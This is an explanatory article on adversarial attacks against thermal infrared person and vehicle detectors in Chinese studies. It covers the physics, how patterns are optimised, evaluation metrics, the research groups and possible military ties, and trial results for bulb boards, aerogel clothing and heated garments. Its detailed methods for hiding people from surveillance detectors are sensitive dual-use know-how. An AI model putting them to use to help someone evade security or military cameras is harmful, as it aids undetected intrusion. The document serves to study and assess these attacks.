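# Adversarial robustness of infrared and thermal target detection in Chinese studies

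## How does a thermal detector see, and what does it mean to attack one?

Infrared target detection means automatically finding people, vehicles and other objects in images from thermal cameras, which record heat radiation instead of reflected light. Security cameras, cars and military reconnaissance systems use it in darkness, smoke and fog. The software, called a detector, is now usually a neural network that draws a box around each person or vehicle and gives the box a confidence score. A detector's adversarial robustness is how well it still finds its targets when somebody has deliberately changed how those targets look to the camera.

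Since 2021, researchers at Chinese universities have tested this with boards, clothing and patches that heat, cool or insulate parts of a person or vehicle. Ordinary thermal camouflage tries to suppress the whole heat signal. Zhu, Hu and colleagues point out in *Infrared Invisible Clothing* (2022) that this rarely works completely, partly because a person has to breathe and breath is warm. An adversarial pattern leaves much of the heat signal in place and rearranges it. A guard watching the screen would probably still make out an oddly blotched human figure, but if the attack works, the network's score for that figure falls too low to raise an alarm.

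### What a thermal camera records

Every surface emits radiation with a power per square metre of εσT⁴, where T is the temperature in kelvins, σ is a constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m²K⁴), and ε is the emissivity, a number between 0 and 1 that compares the surface with a perfect emitter, or black body. A black surface emits about 497 W/m² at 306 K (33 °C, roughly the temperature of bare skin) and about 418 W/m² at 293 K (20 °C). The outside of well-insulated cloth stays close to air temperature, so on a 20 °C evening the camera receives about 16% less radiation from it than from the skin next to it. The cloth therefore looks darker than the skin in the usual display, which shows warmer surfaces as brighter.

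The contrast depends on the weather. At an air temperature of 30 °C, the same cloth would emit about 478 W/m², and the difference between its emission and that of skin would shrink from 79 W/m² to 19 W/m². In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) suggest this as one possible reason their insulated clothing did somewhat worse outdoors than indoors.

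In theory, lowering a surface's emissivity can make it look equally dark. A surface at 306 K with an emissivity of 0.84 emits as much as a black one at 293 K. But an opaque surface that emits less also reflects more. If everything around it is at 293 K, it reflects 16% of the 418 W/m² arriving from its surroundings, and the total reaching the camera rises to roughly 485 W/m². A low-emissivity surface therefore looks about as cold as whatever it reflects, so it appears much darker under a clear night sky than in a heated room.

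The formula adds up radiation at all wavelengths. The thermal cameras in these studies record only long-wave infrared, the band from 8 to 14 micrometres, where bodies near room temperature radiate most strongly. A warmer surface is still brighter within this band. Other thermal cameras work at 3 to 5 micrometres, and *AdvDyn* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study from China's National University of Defense Technology, lists its restriction to the long-wave band as one of its limitations.

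A thermal camera produces one grey value per pixel, whereas an ordinary photograph has three colour channels. *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2021) notes that thermal images also have far less texture. The stripes on a shirt mostly vanish, because both dyes sit on cloth of the same temperature and radiate about equally well. Low-resolution sensors lose further detail. Several of the studies use FLIR ADAS, a set of about 10,000 thermal images of streets and highways in Santa Barbara, California. Its camera has 640 × 512 pixels and a 45-degree field of view, so one pixel covers about 2 centimetres at 15 metres. At 50 metres, one pixel covers more than 6 centimetres, and a standing adult is under 30 pixels tall.

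In *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling*, Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026) describe the average grey value of a class of objects as an increasing function of the radiation that reaches the camera, plus an error from noise or tampering. In one of their data sets, the grey levels of cars and people differed between clear days, overcast days and dusk, but which of the two was brighter mostly stayed the same. Grey values therefore do not measure temperature directly. Contrast matters more to an attacker than absolute temperature, because a patch looks dark only in comparison with its surroundings.

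Near-infrared light lies just beyond visible red, at wavelengths of around one micrometre, and objects at room temperature emit practically none of it. Unlike a thermal camera, a near-infrared camera therefore needs sunlight or a lamp, as an ordinary camera does. Many ordinary camera chips also respond to near-infrared. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) used this to attack traffic sign recognition. They shone an infrared flashlight through a printed transparent film onto the sign, and a camera without an infrared filter recorded a pattern that people could not see. A thermal camera would have picked up next to nothing, since the light hardly warms the sign. Papers on thermal attacks tend to use "infrared" to mean only thermal infrared.

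### From grey values to boxes

The earlier thermal studies attack YOLOv3, a detector that Redmon and Farhadi (2018) built for ordinary photographs and that others have retrained on thermal images. For each candidate box, it outputs four numbers that give the box's position and size, an objectness score between 0 and 1 that estimates whether the box holds an object of any kind, and a class score for each category in the training data, such as person or car. The network lays three grids of different resolutions over the image and proposes three boxes per grid cell. For the 416 × 416 pixel input used in the early Tsinghua University studies, that makes 10,647 candidates per image, nearly all of them on empty background with scores close to zero.

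To turn these candidates into detections, the software discards every box that scores below a confidence threshold, then removes near-duplicate boxes on the same object. If the best box on a pedestrian scores 0.62, the software reports the pedestrian at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7, even though the image and the network are the same. Operators choose a compromise, because a high threshold misses real people and a low one raises false alarms. The studies use different thresholds, such as 0.3 in the physical trials by Chen and colleagues and 0.7 in the 2026 clothing study by Zhu and colleagues.

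Other detectors produce their boxes differently. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions and then classifies them, and DETR replaces the grid with the attention mechanism used in language models. For an attacker, their outputs differ little. Yong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection*, treat any detector as a source of boxes with one confidence score each.

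### Pushing the score down

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a neural network get it wrong. *Review of adversarial examples for object detection* (2022), a Chinese survey, divides the alterations into global ones, which may change every pixel, and local ones. Global alterations normally require access to the image file, but a local one, the adversarial patch, can be a real object in front of the camera. The thermal studies therefore concentrate on patches and on clothing that works like a large patch.

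The infrared attacks are modelled on one designed for visible light. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, printed a patch on cardboard for a person to hold in front of the body. They found its pattern by optimisation. Starting from random pixels, they pasted the patch onto people in stored photographs, ran the detector, calculated how each pixel affected the score, adjusted all the pixels slightly, and repeated the process. The network did not change. In tests on stored photographs, at a threshold of 0.4, the detector found 26% of the people it had found without a patch, compared with 87% when the patch was random noise.

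Thys and colleagues also tested which scores to lower. Lowering only the class score for "person" was much less effective, and the detector still found 78% of the people. In one case, lowering the class and objectness scores together produced a patch that looked like a teddy bear, another category in the training data. Such a patch works less well against a network whose training data contain no teddy bears. Lowering objectness alone worked best, and the thermal studies adopted this approach.

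The 2021 bulb-board study by Zhu and colleagues states the goal in a form that later work mostly varies:

minimise over δ: (1/N) Σᵢ 𝔼ₜ [ f(x̃ᵢₜ, θ) ], for i = 1 to N and t drawn from T

Here δ is the pattern, the only thing the optimiser may change, and N is the number of pedestrians in the training data. T is a set of transformations, such as small rotations, changes in size and brightness, and added noise, and t is one of them picked at random. x̃ᵢₜ is the picture of pedestrian i with the transformed pattern pasted on. f is the objectness score from the detector, whose parameters θ stay fixed. 𝔼ₜ is the average over the random transformations. The optimiser searches for the one pattern that gives the lowest average score across many people and many ways the pattern might appear.

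Averaging over people keeps the pattern from fitting only one body. Averaging over transformations guards against a common failure in early work, where a pattern that fooled a network in a stored image stopped working when a camera filmed it from a slightly different angle. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced this method as expectation over transformation (EOT). For example, one pattern might lower the score to 0.05 from straight ahead but leave it at 0.90 when the person turns, while another gives 0.30 in both positions. An optimiser that tests only the frontal view picks the first pattern. One that averages over both views picks the second, which has an average score of 0.30 rather than 0.475 and keeps the person under a threshold of 0.5 in both positions.

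The best-known demonstration is a 3D-printed turtle with an optimised surface. An image classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from many viewpoints, and a turtle in 2. Athalye and colleagues found that an alteration generally has to be more conspicuous to survive a wider range of transformations. They also concede that the simulated transformations used to optimise the surface cannot match the physical world exactly.

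For thermal images, the simulation needs to include some additional variations. The 2022 clothing study by Zhu and colleagues simulates the irregular stretching of cloth. The 2026 study varies the grey level of the insulated areas, because it changes with air temperature. It also switches between thermal textures of the same garment, photographed by day and night, indoors and outdoors, and renders the garment on a three-dimensional figure from all sides. Chen and colleagues make the simulated disturbance depend on how cluttered the scene is and how small the target appears.

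Studies agree less about which score to minimise when several boxes cover the same person. The simplest choice is to take the highest one, as the bulb-board study does. The 2026 clothing study takes the highest among the boxes that overlap the wearer, so that bystanders in the background do not distort the result. Yong and colleagues argue that lowering only the top score may leave a neighbouring box in place, so they penalise all the boxes on the target together. Their penalty for a box with score s is −log(1 − s), which is 2.3 at a score of 0.9 and only 0.1 at a score of 0.1, so the most confident boxes have the most influence on the optimisation. Chen and colleagues depart further from the template by targeting the network's internal features, trying to make those of the person resemble those of the background. Most studies also add terms that keep the design practical to make, for example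 by limiting the amount of material.

All this requires the gradient, which measures how each part of the pattern affects the score. Calculating it takes access to the network's parameters, and an attack with that access is called white-box. In a black-box attack, the designer lacks the parameters. Zimmer and colleagues assume a black-box attacker who can still feed images to the system and read its output probabilities, for instance through a car's debug interface. Other attackers have no access at all, so they design the pattern on a detector of their own and hope it also works on the one they are attacking. Researchers call this effect transfer, and it is not guaranteed. Thys and colleagues report that their patches, designed on YOLOv2, did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN. The Chinese survey found that most attacks on detectors were white-box, and explains that detectors are complex,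 so a reliable attack needs more information about the model.

The standard way to improve transfer is to design the pattern against an ensemble of detectors, minimising the sum of their scores. A pattern that exploits a quirk of one network then gains little if the others still detect the person. The pattern may still fail against a detector outside the ensemble, and only a test on such a detector can show whether it works.

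### Making a pattern out of heat

An attacker targeting a visible-light camera can easily print almost any pattern, but a printed pattern doesn't work against a thermal camera. Ink changes the colours a sheet of paper reflects but not its temperature, and it barely changes the paper's emissivity, so the camera shows a nearly uniform rectangle. In their 2021 study, Zhu and colleagues tried the visible-light method in greyscale. The patch worked well in software, but it consisted of fine grey noise that no thermal material could easily reproduce, so they used a board of small bulbs instead.

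εσT⁴ leaves an attacker two quantities to work on, temperature and emissivity, and since temperature can go up or down there are three physical means. One is heating. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026), which sketches the history of the field, places bulbs and heating films at its start and describes a later move to passive hot or cold materials attached to the target. Insulating or cooling is the means behind the aerogel clothing from Tsinghua, aerogel being a very light and porous insulator. The remaining one is to change emissivity, with metal foil for instance, or with electrically controlled surfaces that alter how strongly they radiate while their temperature stays put.

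Chen and colleagues argue that heated patterns blur at the edges and drift because heat spreads sideways and leaks into the air, and that heating also drains the power supply. Materials of differing emissivity keep sharp edges but offer only two or three distinct grey levels. The 2022 clothing study preferred temperature on the ground that radiation responds more strongly to it. Radiation does rise with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so 1% more temperature means about 4% more radiation, while 1% more emissivity means only 1% more. But this alone does not settle which method is stronger, because emissivity can vary over a much wider range. It runs from above 0.9 for most fabrics to below 0.1 for polished metal, whereas 1% of skin temperature is already 3 kelvins and insulated cloth cannot get much colder than its surroundings.

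Because so few grey levels are available, a thermal pattern has to carry its information in its geometry. Yong and colleagues say that shape takes over the role that colour plays in visible-light patches. The optimiser therefore adjusts a map of covered and uncovered cells, the positions of a set of identical squares, or the outline of one piece of material.

### Counting success

Most results are reported using two measures, which assess different things. Average precision (AP) rates the detector over all thresholds at once. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual procedure. A detected box is correct if it overlaps an annotated person's box enough, typically if the area they share is more than half of the total area they cover. At each threshold, precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of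 annotated people it finds. Varying the threshold traces a curve of precision against recall, and AP is the area under that curve.

For example, a detector might be tested on a handful of images containing four people. It finds three of them, with scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and misses the fourth. It also draws a box around a warm air vent, with a score of 0.80. When the boxes are ranked by score, precision is 100% at each of the first two people and 75% at the third, because one of the four boxes is wrong. Each person accounts for a quarter of the recall axis, so AP is 0.25 × (1 + 1 + 0.75), or 69%. All four people then put on a patterned garment. The detector now finds only one of them, with a score of 0.55, and still gives the vent 0.80. The one correct box ranks below the false one, so precision there is 50% and AP is 0.25 × 0.5, or 12.5%, an AP drop of 56 percentage points.

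The papers tend to write such a figure as "dropped by 56%". The earlier Tsinghua studies take the detector's own output on the unaltered images as the correct answer, so the starting point is 100% and a drop in percentage points is the same number as a drop in per cent.

Attack success rate (ASR) is simpler. In the 2026 clothing study, it is the share of annotated people who go undetected at one fixed threshold. In the example, three of the four wearers go undetected at a threshold of 0.5, so the ASR is 75%. At 0.7, it is 100%. Without the garment, the ASR is still 25% and 50% at those thresholds, because detectors also miss some people who aren't wearing it. In software tests, Zhu and colleagues measured an ASR of 4.65% for ordinary clothing.

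AP depends only on the order of the scores. If a garment lowered every wearer's score from 0.9 to 0.3 and no false box scored above 0.3, AP would stay at 100% while ASR at a threshold of 0.5 rose from 0% to 100%. The two metrics can also disagree about which detector an attack harmed more. Chen and colleagues report that their pattern cut the AP of the detector YOLOv5 to 38% with an ASR of 81%, and the AP of Faster R-CNN to 14% with an ASR of only 60%. An AP drop in one paper therefore can't be compared with an ASR in another, and two ASRs can be compared only at the same threshold. Yong and colleagues say that the choice of threshold can move the ASR of some published attacks from over 90% to below 20%.

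An attack's measured effect can also depend on whether the test is digital or physical. In a digital test, software pastes the pattern into stored images. In a physical trial, people wear or carry the real object, or mount it on a vehicle, and film it with a thermal camera. Digital tests are easy to repeat thousands of times, but they include only the disturbances the programmer thought of. The bulb board lowered the AP of YOLOv3 by 64 points in the digital test and by 34 when people carried it past a camera. Both kinds of test need a control, such as a blank board or a randomly arranged pattern of the same size, because covering part of a person with anything makes that person harder to detect.

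## Who does this research in China, and what do they say it is for?

Xiaolin Hu's group at Tsinghua University in Beijing started this line of research in 2021 with its board of bulbs. Researchers at at least nine other Chinese institutions have since taken it up. Three belong to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The rest are civilian universities, though some have a long history of defence work. Nearly all the researchers write about civil uses such as security cameras and cars.

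### The groups

Xiaopei Zhu of Tsinghua's School of Integrated Circuits is the lead author of the bulb-board study, both clothing studies, and *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* (2024). The last of these deals with cars instead of people and has co-authors at Beijing Forestry University and the University of California, Berkeley.

At Beihang University, an aerospace university also in Beijing, Xingxing Wei's group works on both attack and defence. In *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations*, Wei, Yu and Huang (2023) hid people and vehicles with a cut piece of insulation. In *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-Modal Attacks in the Physical World*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) designed a single patch to fool a visible-light detector and a thermal detector at the same time. Wei and Yao Huang also co-wrote the 2026 study by Zhao and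 colleagues on making detectors harder to fool.

A different Wei, Hui Wei of Wuhan University, shares first authorship of *HOTCOLD Block* (2023), a study of warming and cooling pastes, with Zhixiang Wang of the University of Tokyo. Their co-authors work in Wuhan, in Tokyo and at ETH Zurich.

Chengyin Hu has published this research from two Chinese universities. At the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China (UESTC) in Chengdu, Hu was first author of *Adversarial Infrared Blocks* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), which tested a black-box attack with hot and cold blocks on people from several angles. Two more papers from Chengdu followed in December 2023. *Adversarial Infrared Curves* (Hu and Shi, 2023) replaced the blocks with curved shapes, and *Two-stage optimized unified adversarial patch for attacking visible-infrared cross-modal detectors* (Hu and Shi, 2023) covered attacks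 on systems with two cameras. By 2026 Hu was at the Karamay campus of China University of Petroleum-Beijing, in Xinjiang, and was first author of *Thermal Topology Collapse*. This research probably appears at a petroleum university because Hu changed jobs and kept working on the subject.

Two groups work in Xi'an, one at Xidian University and one at Northwestern Polytechnical University. At Xidian, Li, Wan and colleagues built a board whose heat pattern they can reset electrically (*AdvDisplay*, 2025). At Northwestern Polytechnical, Zhou, Li and colleagues assembled patches from materials of different emissivity (*Infrared Adversarial Patch Generation Based on Reinforcement Learning*, 2024), and Dai and Jiang worked on attacks that alter the whole image (*An Optimized Global Disturbance Adversarial Attack Method for Infrared Object Detection*, 2023).

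The military institutions are the National University of Defense Technology (where Chen and colleagues wrote *AdvDyn*), the Army Engineering University in Nanjing, and the Chinese Academy of Military Science. The Nanjing authors present their patch as a red-team tool for civil systems, which defenders use to attack their own system and find its weaknesses. The Academy was a partner of UESTC in the 2023 study by Hu and colleagues. Three of the six authors gave the Academy as their employer, including both corresponding authors, who answer for a paper after publication. One of the three used an e-mail address at the National University of Defense Technology.

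### What the authors say it is for

The table gives the funders and uses that six of the teams name in their papers.

| Institution | Study | Funders named | Uses of thermal detection named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua | Zhu and colleagues, 2022 | National Natural Science Foundation of China; Tsinghua-Toyota Joint Research Fund | Temperature measurement, security monitoring, automated driving |
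| Beihang | Wei and colleagues, 2023 | National Key R&D Program; National Natural Science Foundation | Security surveillance, remote sensing |
| Wuhan, with Tokyo and Zurich | Wei and colleagues, 2023 | The same two, plus Hubei province, a Huawei-linked fund, the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science, and a joint project with the Japanese company Mercari | Automated driving, night surveillance, temperature measurement |
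| UESTC and Academy of Military Science | Hu and colleagues, 2023 | None in the first version | Pedestrian detection, automated driving |
| Xidian | Li and colleagues, 2025 | National Natural Science Foundation | Military, security surveillance, automated driving |
| Northwestern Polytechnical | Zhou and colleagues, 2024 | National Natural Science Foundation | "Certain specialized scenarios" |

The stated uses include temperature measurement because of the pandemic. In 2022 Zhu and colleagues cited the rapid fever checks that thermal cameras had made possible. Dai and Jiang also mention the epidemic, along with transport, medicine and industry. *Thermal Topology Collapse* adds perimeter surveillance and monitoring pedestrians at night.

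The introductions then tend to argue that people's safety depends on thermal detectors, that neural networks are easy to fool, and that somebody should therefore find the weaknesses before a criminal does. In a similar ethics statement, the Wuhan and Tokyo researchers warn that the materials for such an attack are easy to get and say they hope to motivate better defences. The Tsinghua researchers concede that attackers could abuse the technique, but add that attacks also stimulate research on protection. In the journal version of their block study, Hu and colleagues also raise the legal liability of anybody who uses the technique.

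All six teams in the table test at least one defence, such as retraining the detector on attacked images, but they usually give it only a paragraph or two near the end of the paper. They put most of their effort into making the attack stronger, cheaper and less conspicuous. The Tsinghua team presents its clothing as a new route to "infrared stealth" and says the low cost would permit mass production. Wei, Yu and Huang at Beihang criticise the bulb board because it gives off heat, which doesn't help someone who needs to hide a heat source.

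Such passages are consistent with camouflage research, but also with ordinary security research, where a threat counts as serious if an attacker can carry it out cheaply and without being noticed. Some details fit a civil setting better. The Wuhan and Chengdu teams put much of their effort into hiding the pastes under clothes so that passers-by don't notice them, which matters in a shopping street but hardly at all on a battlefield at night. In all six studies, the physical trials with people took place within 15 metres of the camera. That is a plausible distance for a security camera, but it is also what fits into a university building.

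### What would show a military link?

Evidence connecting a paper with defence could come from where its authors work, who paid for it or which laboratory hosted it, or what use its authors say they have in mind. Some of these are much stronger evidence than others.

The strongest evidence here is who employs the researchers. Wen Yao, Tingsong Jiang and Xiaoqian Chen, who are corresponding authors on a study about hiding people from thermal detectors, work at the Academy of Military Science. A military research institute has therefore spent working time on the problem and knows the method at first hand. The three had earlier co-written a study of a camouflage pattern for vehicles in visible light, so they were probably doing more than a favour for colleagues in Chengdu. An army may want to hide its soldiers, or to know how easily someone could slip past the thermal cameras around its own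 bases. The affiliation does not show which of these the PLA cares about, or that anyone ordered the work or turned it into equipment.

Employment at a civilian university is much weaker evidence. Beihang and Northwestern Polytechnical are among seven universities under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology that are known for their close ties to the defence industry, so some military interest in this subject at either would be unsurprising. But both also do a great deal of civil research, and a university affiliation does not show which kind of project a paper came from. The Beihang paper mentions only surveillance and remote sensing.

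The National Natural Science Foundation, which appears in five of the six rows, is China's main public funder of basic research and supports work in every branch of science, so a grant from it does not show whether a project is for defence. Some of its programmes also have co-sponsors. One of the three grant numbers in the Tsinghua clothing paper begins with a U, the foundation's prefix for grants it funds jointly with a partner such as a province, a ministry or a company. The authors do not name the partner.

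The Toyota fund suggests a civilian purpose instead, since a carmaker has an obvious interest in systems that detect pedestrians in the dark. The acknowledgement doesn't specify what the fund paid for, however, so this too is only a hint. The mixture of Chinese, Japanese and corporate money behind the Wuhan study is stronger evidence, because a military sponsor would be unlikely to share a sensitive project with a Tokyo online marketplace. Even so, an army can use a published method regardless of who paid for the research.

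Tsinghua's "State Key Laboratory of Intelligent Technology and Systems" holds a civil title that China gives to leading laboratories in many fields, although the name may sound like a defence establishment to foreign readers. Xidian's key laboratory comes under the Ministry of Education. China has a separate class of key laboratories for national defence, and none of the six teams in the table lists one.

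The Xidian paper stands out in what it says about applications. Li and colleagues begin by saying that thermal imaging is widely used in "military, security surveillance, and autonomous driving", and cite a general review of thermal imaging. This is true of the technology, but they never say that they built their board for the armed forces, and the word "military" in an opening sentence is weak evidence that they did. In their trial, a volunteer held up the board 1 to 5 metres from a small camera with 160 × 120 pixels.

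Civil wording doesn't prove a civil purpose either. In the clearest case, Hu and colleagues mention pedestrian detection and automated driving and nothing military, even though half of them worked for the PLA. Most of these papers went to international computer-vision and AI conferences or journals, whose reviewers are used to reading about self-driving cars. The researchers had good reason to choose examples those reviewers would recognise, whatever other uses they had in mind.

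*Adversarial Patch Attack Based Camouflage And Deception Method* (2025), by contrast, is openly military. Yang, Li and colleagues work at the China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology, a state developer of rockets and missiles, and published the paper in the Chinese journal *Missiles and Space Vehicles*. They call research on camouflage against "intelligent reconnaissance" urgent, and design patches that make a neural network assign a target to a wrong category of their choosing. The abstract does not mention infrared, so the paper is not evidence about thermal attacks, but it shows that people in China's missile industry study adversarial patches as camouflage and are willing to say so publicly. The lack of a stated military purpose in the other papers is therefore some evidence that they have none, but it is weak because they were written for a different audience.

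None of the six teams in the table reports a military contract, a trial with troops or a test on a military detector. The papers support the view that PLA researchers take an active interest in these attacks, but not the stronger claim that the university work as a whole is a military camouflage programme presented as civilian research.

### The same research elsewhere

Researchers outside China have also worked on this problem, and Wei and colleagues at Beihang cite two American studies that predate the bulb board. In 2019 Uche Osahor and Nasser Nasrabadi altered infrared images so that a network missed the targets in them, and in 2020 DeMarcus Edwards and Danda Rawat did something similar with a ship detector. Both teams changed the pixels of stored images and built nothing physical.

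The 2019 paper appeared in a conference volume on artificial intelligence for "multi-domain operations", the US military's term for fighting on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace at once. By the standard applied above, its inclusion there is a clearer sign of military interest than anything in the Tsinghua or Wuhan papers.

Researchers abroad also moved on to physical devices. Li and colleagues list a heated board made of resistors, which the American team of Bendelac, Manville, Harguess and Rodriguez described in 2021, the same year as Tsinghua's bulbs. They also list two South Korean studies, from 2022 and 2023, in which Kim and co-authors attacked detectors that combine visible and thermal images. The 2023 study used a transparent low-emissivity film.

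Chinese authors have not always known of this work. The Wuhan and Tokyo team wrote in 2023 that, as far as they knew, only two publications had dealt with the security of thermal imaging, both from Tsinghua. The Chinese teams also use tools and data from other countries. The thermal studies adapted a Belgian patch attack on person detectors, and YOLOv3 comes from the United States. All six teams in the table developed their attacks on images that the American company FLIR took with its own thermal cameras, except for Beihang's work on vehicles, which used a French collection of aerial images.

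## Can a heated board or insulated clothing hide a person?

Between 2021 and 2023, the Tsinghua group built a hand-held board of small bulbs, clothing with pieces of aerogel on it, and clothing with electric heaters. In physical trials, all three made YOLOv3 miss people more often than a blank or randomly arranged version did, but none reliably hid a person. The aerogel clothing worked less well at a distance, and the patterns were much less effective against detectors they weren't designed for.

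### The bulb board

*Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), a survey of the wider field, calls the bulb board the first physical attack on a thermal person detector. Zhu and colleagues had first tried a free pixel pattern, which cut the AP of YOLOv3 by 74.57 points in software but was too fine-grained to reproduce with heat.

They then worked backwards from something they could build. They took a thermal image of a single bulb and found that the temperature around it falls off in a bell curve, or Gaussian. Bulb i on a board therefore adds a round, bright spot to the image:

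gᵢ(x, y) = s · exp(−[(x − pᵢ)² + (y − qᵢ)²] / 2σ²)

Here (pᵢ, qᵢ) is the position of the bulb, s is how much brighter the centre of its spot is than the board, and σ is the spot's width. The whole patch is the sum of the spots on a uniform background. The measurement fixed s and σ, so the optimiser could change only each bulb's coordinates. Because the formula is smooth, the gradient of the detector's score gives the direction to move each bulb.

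A patch of 300 × 300 pixels has 90,000 grey values, whereas the design Zhu and colleagues chose has 22 spots, defined by 44 coordinates. They describe the reduction as nearly a thousandfold, but on these figures it is about two thousandfold. The simpler design lost surprisingly little effectiveness. In software, the 22 spots lowered AP by 64.12 points, about ten fewer than the free pixel pattern, and using 36 spots increased the drop only to 66.88. Most of the effect apparently comes from the coarse arrangement of light and dark, which heat can reproduce.

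A blank patch of the same size lowered the detector's AP by 29.69 points, and a patch of random noise lowered it by 25.05. Doubling the sides of the optimised patch increased the drop to 95.42 points, but the researchers give no figure for a blank patch of that size, which would also have hidden four times as much of the person.

In the physical trial, volunteers walked the same path three times, once with the bulb board, once with a blank board and once with no board. The camera filmed them from 3 to 15 metres away and from up to 45 degrees to either side. The group recorded 20 short videos, half of them indoors, with 1,853 frames, or about a minute of film, for each condition. The bulb board lowered AP by 34.48 points and the blank board by 14.91.

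The photographs in the paper show people disappearing from the detector's output when they hold up the board. The effect was smaller over the full set of videos, where AP fell by 34 points from 100%, to about 65%. AP cannot exceed the share of people the detector finds at its lowest threshold, so YOLOv3 still put a correct box on at least 65% of the people carrying the board, although some of those boxes may have had scores too low to raise an alarm.

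The carrier also had to keep the board facing the camera, and anybody nearby could see the glowing bulbs. Li and colleagues at Xidian point out that bulbs can only add heat and that the board had no temperature feedback, so it couldn't correct a spot that was warmer or cooler than the temperature used in the optimisation. Tiliwalidi, Hu and colleagues (2024) say in *Adversarial Infrared Geometry* that the board fails at varying distances. That seems too harsh, since the trial covered a range of 12 metres. But Zhu and colleagues published only one overall figure for that range, so nobody can tell how well the board worked at 15 metres.

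### Cloth that works wherever the tailor cuts it

Unlike a board, clothing can cover a person from all sides. But it posed two new design problems for Zhu and colleagues in 2022, one with the material and one with the tailoring.

The pattern is a grid of cells, each either covered with aerogel or left bare. Covered cells look dark in infrared, and bare cells look bright because body heat comes through. The group named the design after the QR code it resembles. The pattern is hard to optimise because gradient methods improve a design through many tiny changes, and a cell cannot become 1% more insulated. Trying every combination is also impractical, since even a 20 × 20 grid has about 10¹²⁰ possible combinations.

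The group used a standard way round this called the Gumbel-softmax relaxation. For each cell, the optimiser stores a probability p that the cell is white. Whenever it needs a picture to show the detector, it calculates a provisional grey value for the cell, from 0 for black to 1 for white. With only two options, the calculation comes down to

v = 1 / (1 + exp(−[ln(p / (1 − p)) + g] / τ))

where g is a fresh random number, the difference between two draws from a Gumbel distribution, and τ is a setting known as the temperature, which has nothing to do with heat. The distribution of g is such that v comes out nearer white than black with probability exactly p. The setting τ decides how close v gets to pure black or white. If p is 0.7 and g happens to be −0.3, v is 0.63 at τ = 1, a middling grey that no piece of aerogel could produce, but 0.996 at τ = 0.1. At a low τ, the detector therefore sees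 something very like the real cloth. Yet v still varies smoothly with p, so the gradient shows whether making the cell more likely to be white would raise or lower the person's score. Over many rounds the probabilities can move towards 0 or 1, and the pattern settles.

When patterned cloth is made into clothing, nobody knows in advance which part of it the camera will see. The sleeves and back come from different parts of the sheet, and the wearer turns, bends and covers some of the cloth with an arm. A pattern optimised as a single picture for the middle of the chest might have no effect once a seam or fold cuts through it.

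Zhu and colleagues designed a single tile that repeats across the cloth. During optimisation, the software laid out many copies of the tile, cut a piece from a random position, sometimes across the border between two copies, distorted it the way cloth stretches, and pasted it onto a person in a stored image. A tile that lowered the score only when it appeared whole and centred would have done badly on most of these pieces, so the optimisation favoured tiles that worked at any offset. This is expectation over transformation again, now also averaging over the position of the cut. The disadvantage is that such a pattern cannot exploit the shape of the body, for example by putting dark cells on the parts of the shoulders that the detector relies on most.

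In software, the optimised pattern lowered the AP of YOLOv3 by 87.7 points, a random pattern by 57.9 and a blank one by 30.1.

The group then made the clothing and filmed five volunteers in 120 videos, taking 900 frames for each condition. This trial had the best controls of the three:

| Clothing | AP drop, in points |
|---|---|
| Aerogel in the optimised pattern | 64.6 |
| Aerogel in a random pattern | 28.3 |
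| Aerogel everywhere | 22.8 |
| Ordinary clothes | 4.0 |

The fully insulated clothing blocked more body heat than the patterned clothing but protected its wearer only about a third as well, which goes against the logic of ordinary thermal camouflage. Presumably the wearer appeared as a dark human figure with a warm head, and YOLOv3 could still recognise the outline. The optimised pattern instead breaks up the inside of the figure.

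The clothing hid its wearer in more than 80% of frames at 3 to 7 metres, but its success rate fell at longer distances. It worked least well from the side, where the camera sees a narrower strip of the pattern. Zhu and colleagues, reviewing the design in 2026, report that it took seven people 15 days to make and that the insulation on the outside "looks strange". They also blame the flat simulation, which pasted a distorted image of cloth onto a photograph without modelling the shape of the body under it.

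### Heaters in the clothes, and a return to aerogel

Wei and colleagues, a team from Wuhan and Tokyo, criticised the first two designs as "attention-grabbing", which they said defeated the purpose of such an attack. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Hiding from infrared detectors in real world with adversarial clothes*, replaced the bulbs with flexible carbon-fibre heaters. These produce heat like the board but can be worn like the clothing, and because they can sit inside the garment, a passer-by has little to notice. The group optimised the heaters' combined pattern and, according to Tiliwalidi and colleagues, used a penalty term to constrain their arrangement. In the group's 2026 study, a term of the same name pushes the patches apart, up to a limit, so that they do not overlap.

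Heaters may also work better in hot weather, when insulated cloth loses its contrast, because they can stay warmer than skin. The 2023 abstract reports no test of this.

In software, the heated clothing lowered the AP of YOLOv3 by 66.33 points, and clothing with randomly placed heaters lowered it by 31.33. The physical garments lowered it by 43.95 and 19.21 points, respectively. The heated clothing therefore did somewhat better than the bulb board but clearly worse than the aerogel clothing, which lowered AP by 64.6 points. These were separate trials with different films, so the gap of about 20 points only roughly indicates how much effectiveness the group gave up for a less conspicuous garment. Tiliwalidi and colleagues agree that the heated clothing is the only discreet one of the three, but consider it complicated to deploy.

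All three designs reduced AP less in physical tests than in digital ones. The bulb board's physical AP drop was 54% of its digital drop, compared with 66% for the heated clothing and 74% for the aerogel clothing. The blurring of heated patterns that Chen and colleagues describe could explain this order, but so could other differences between the trials.

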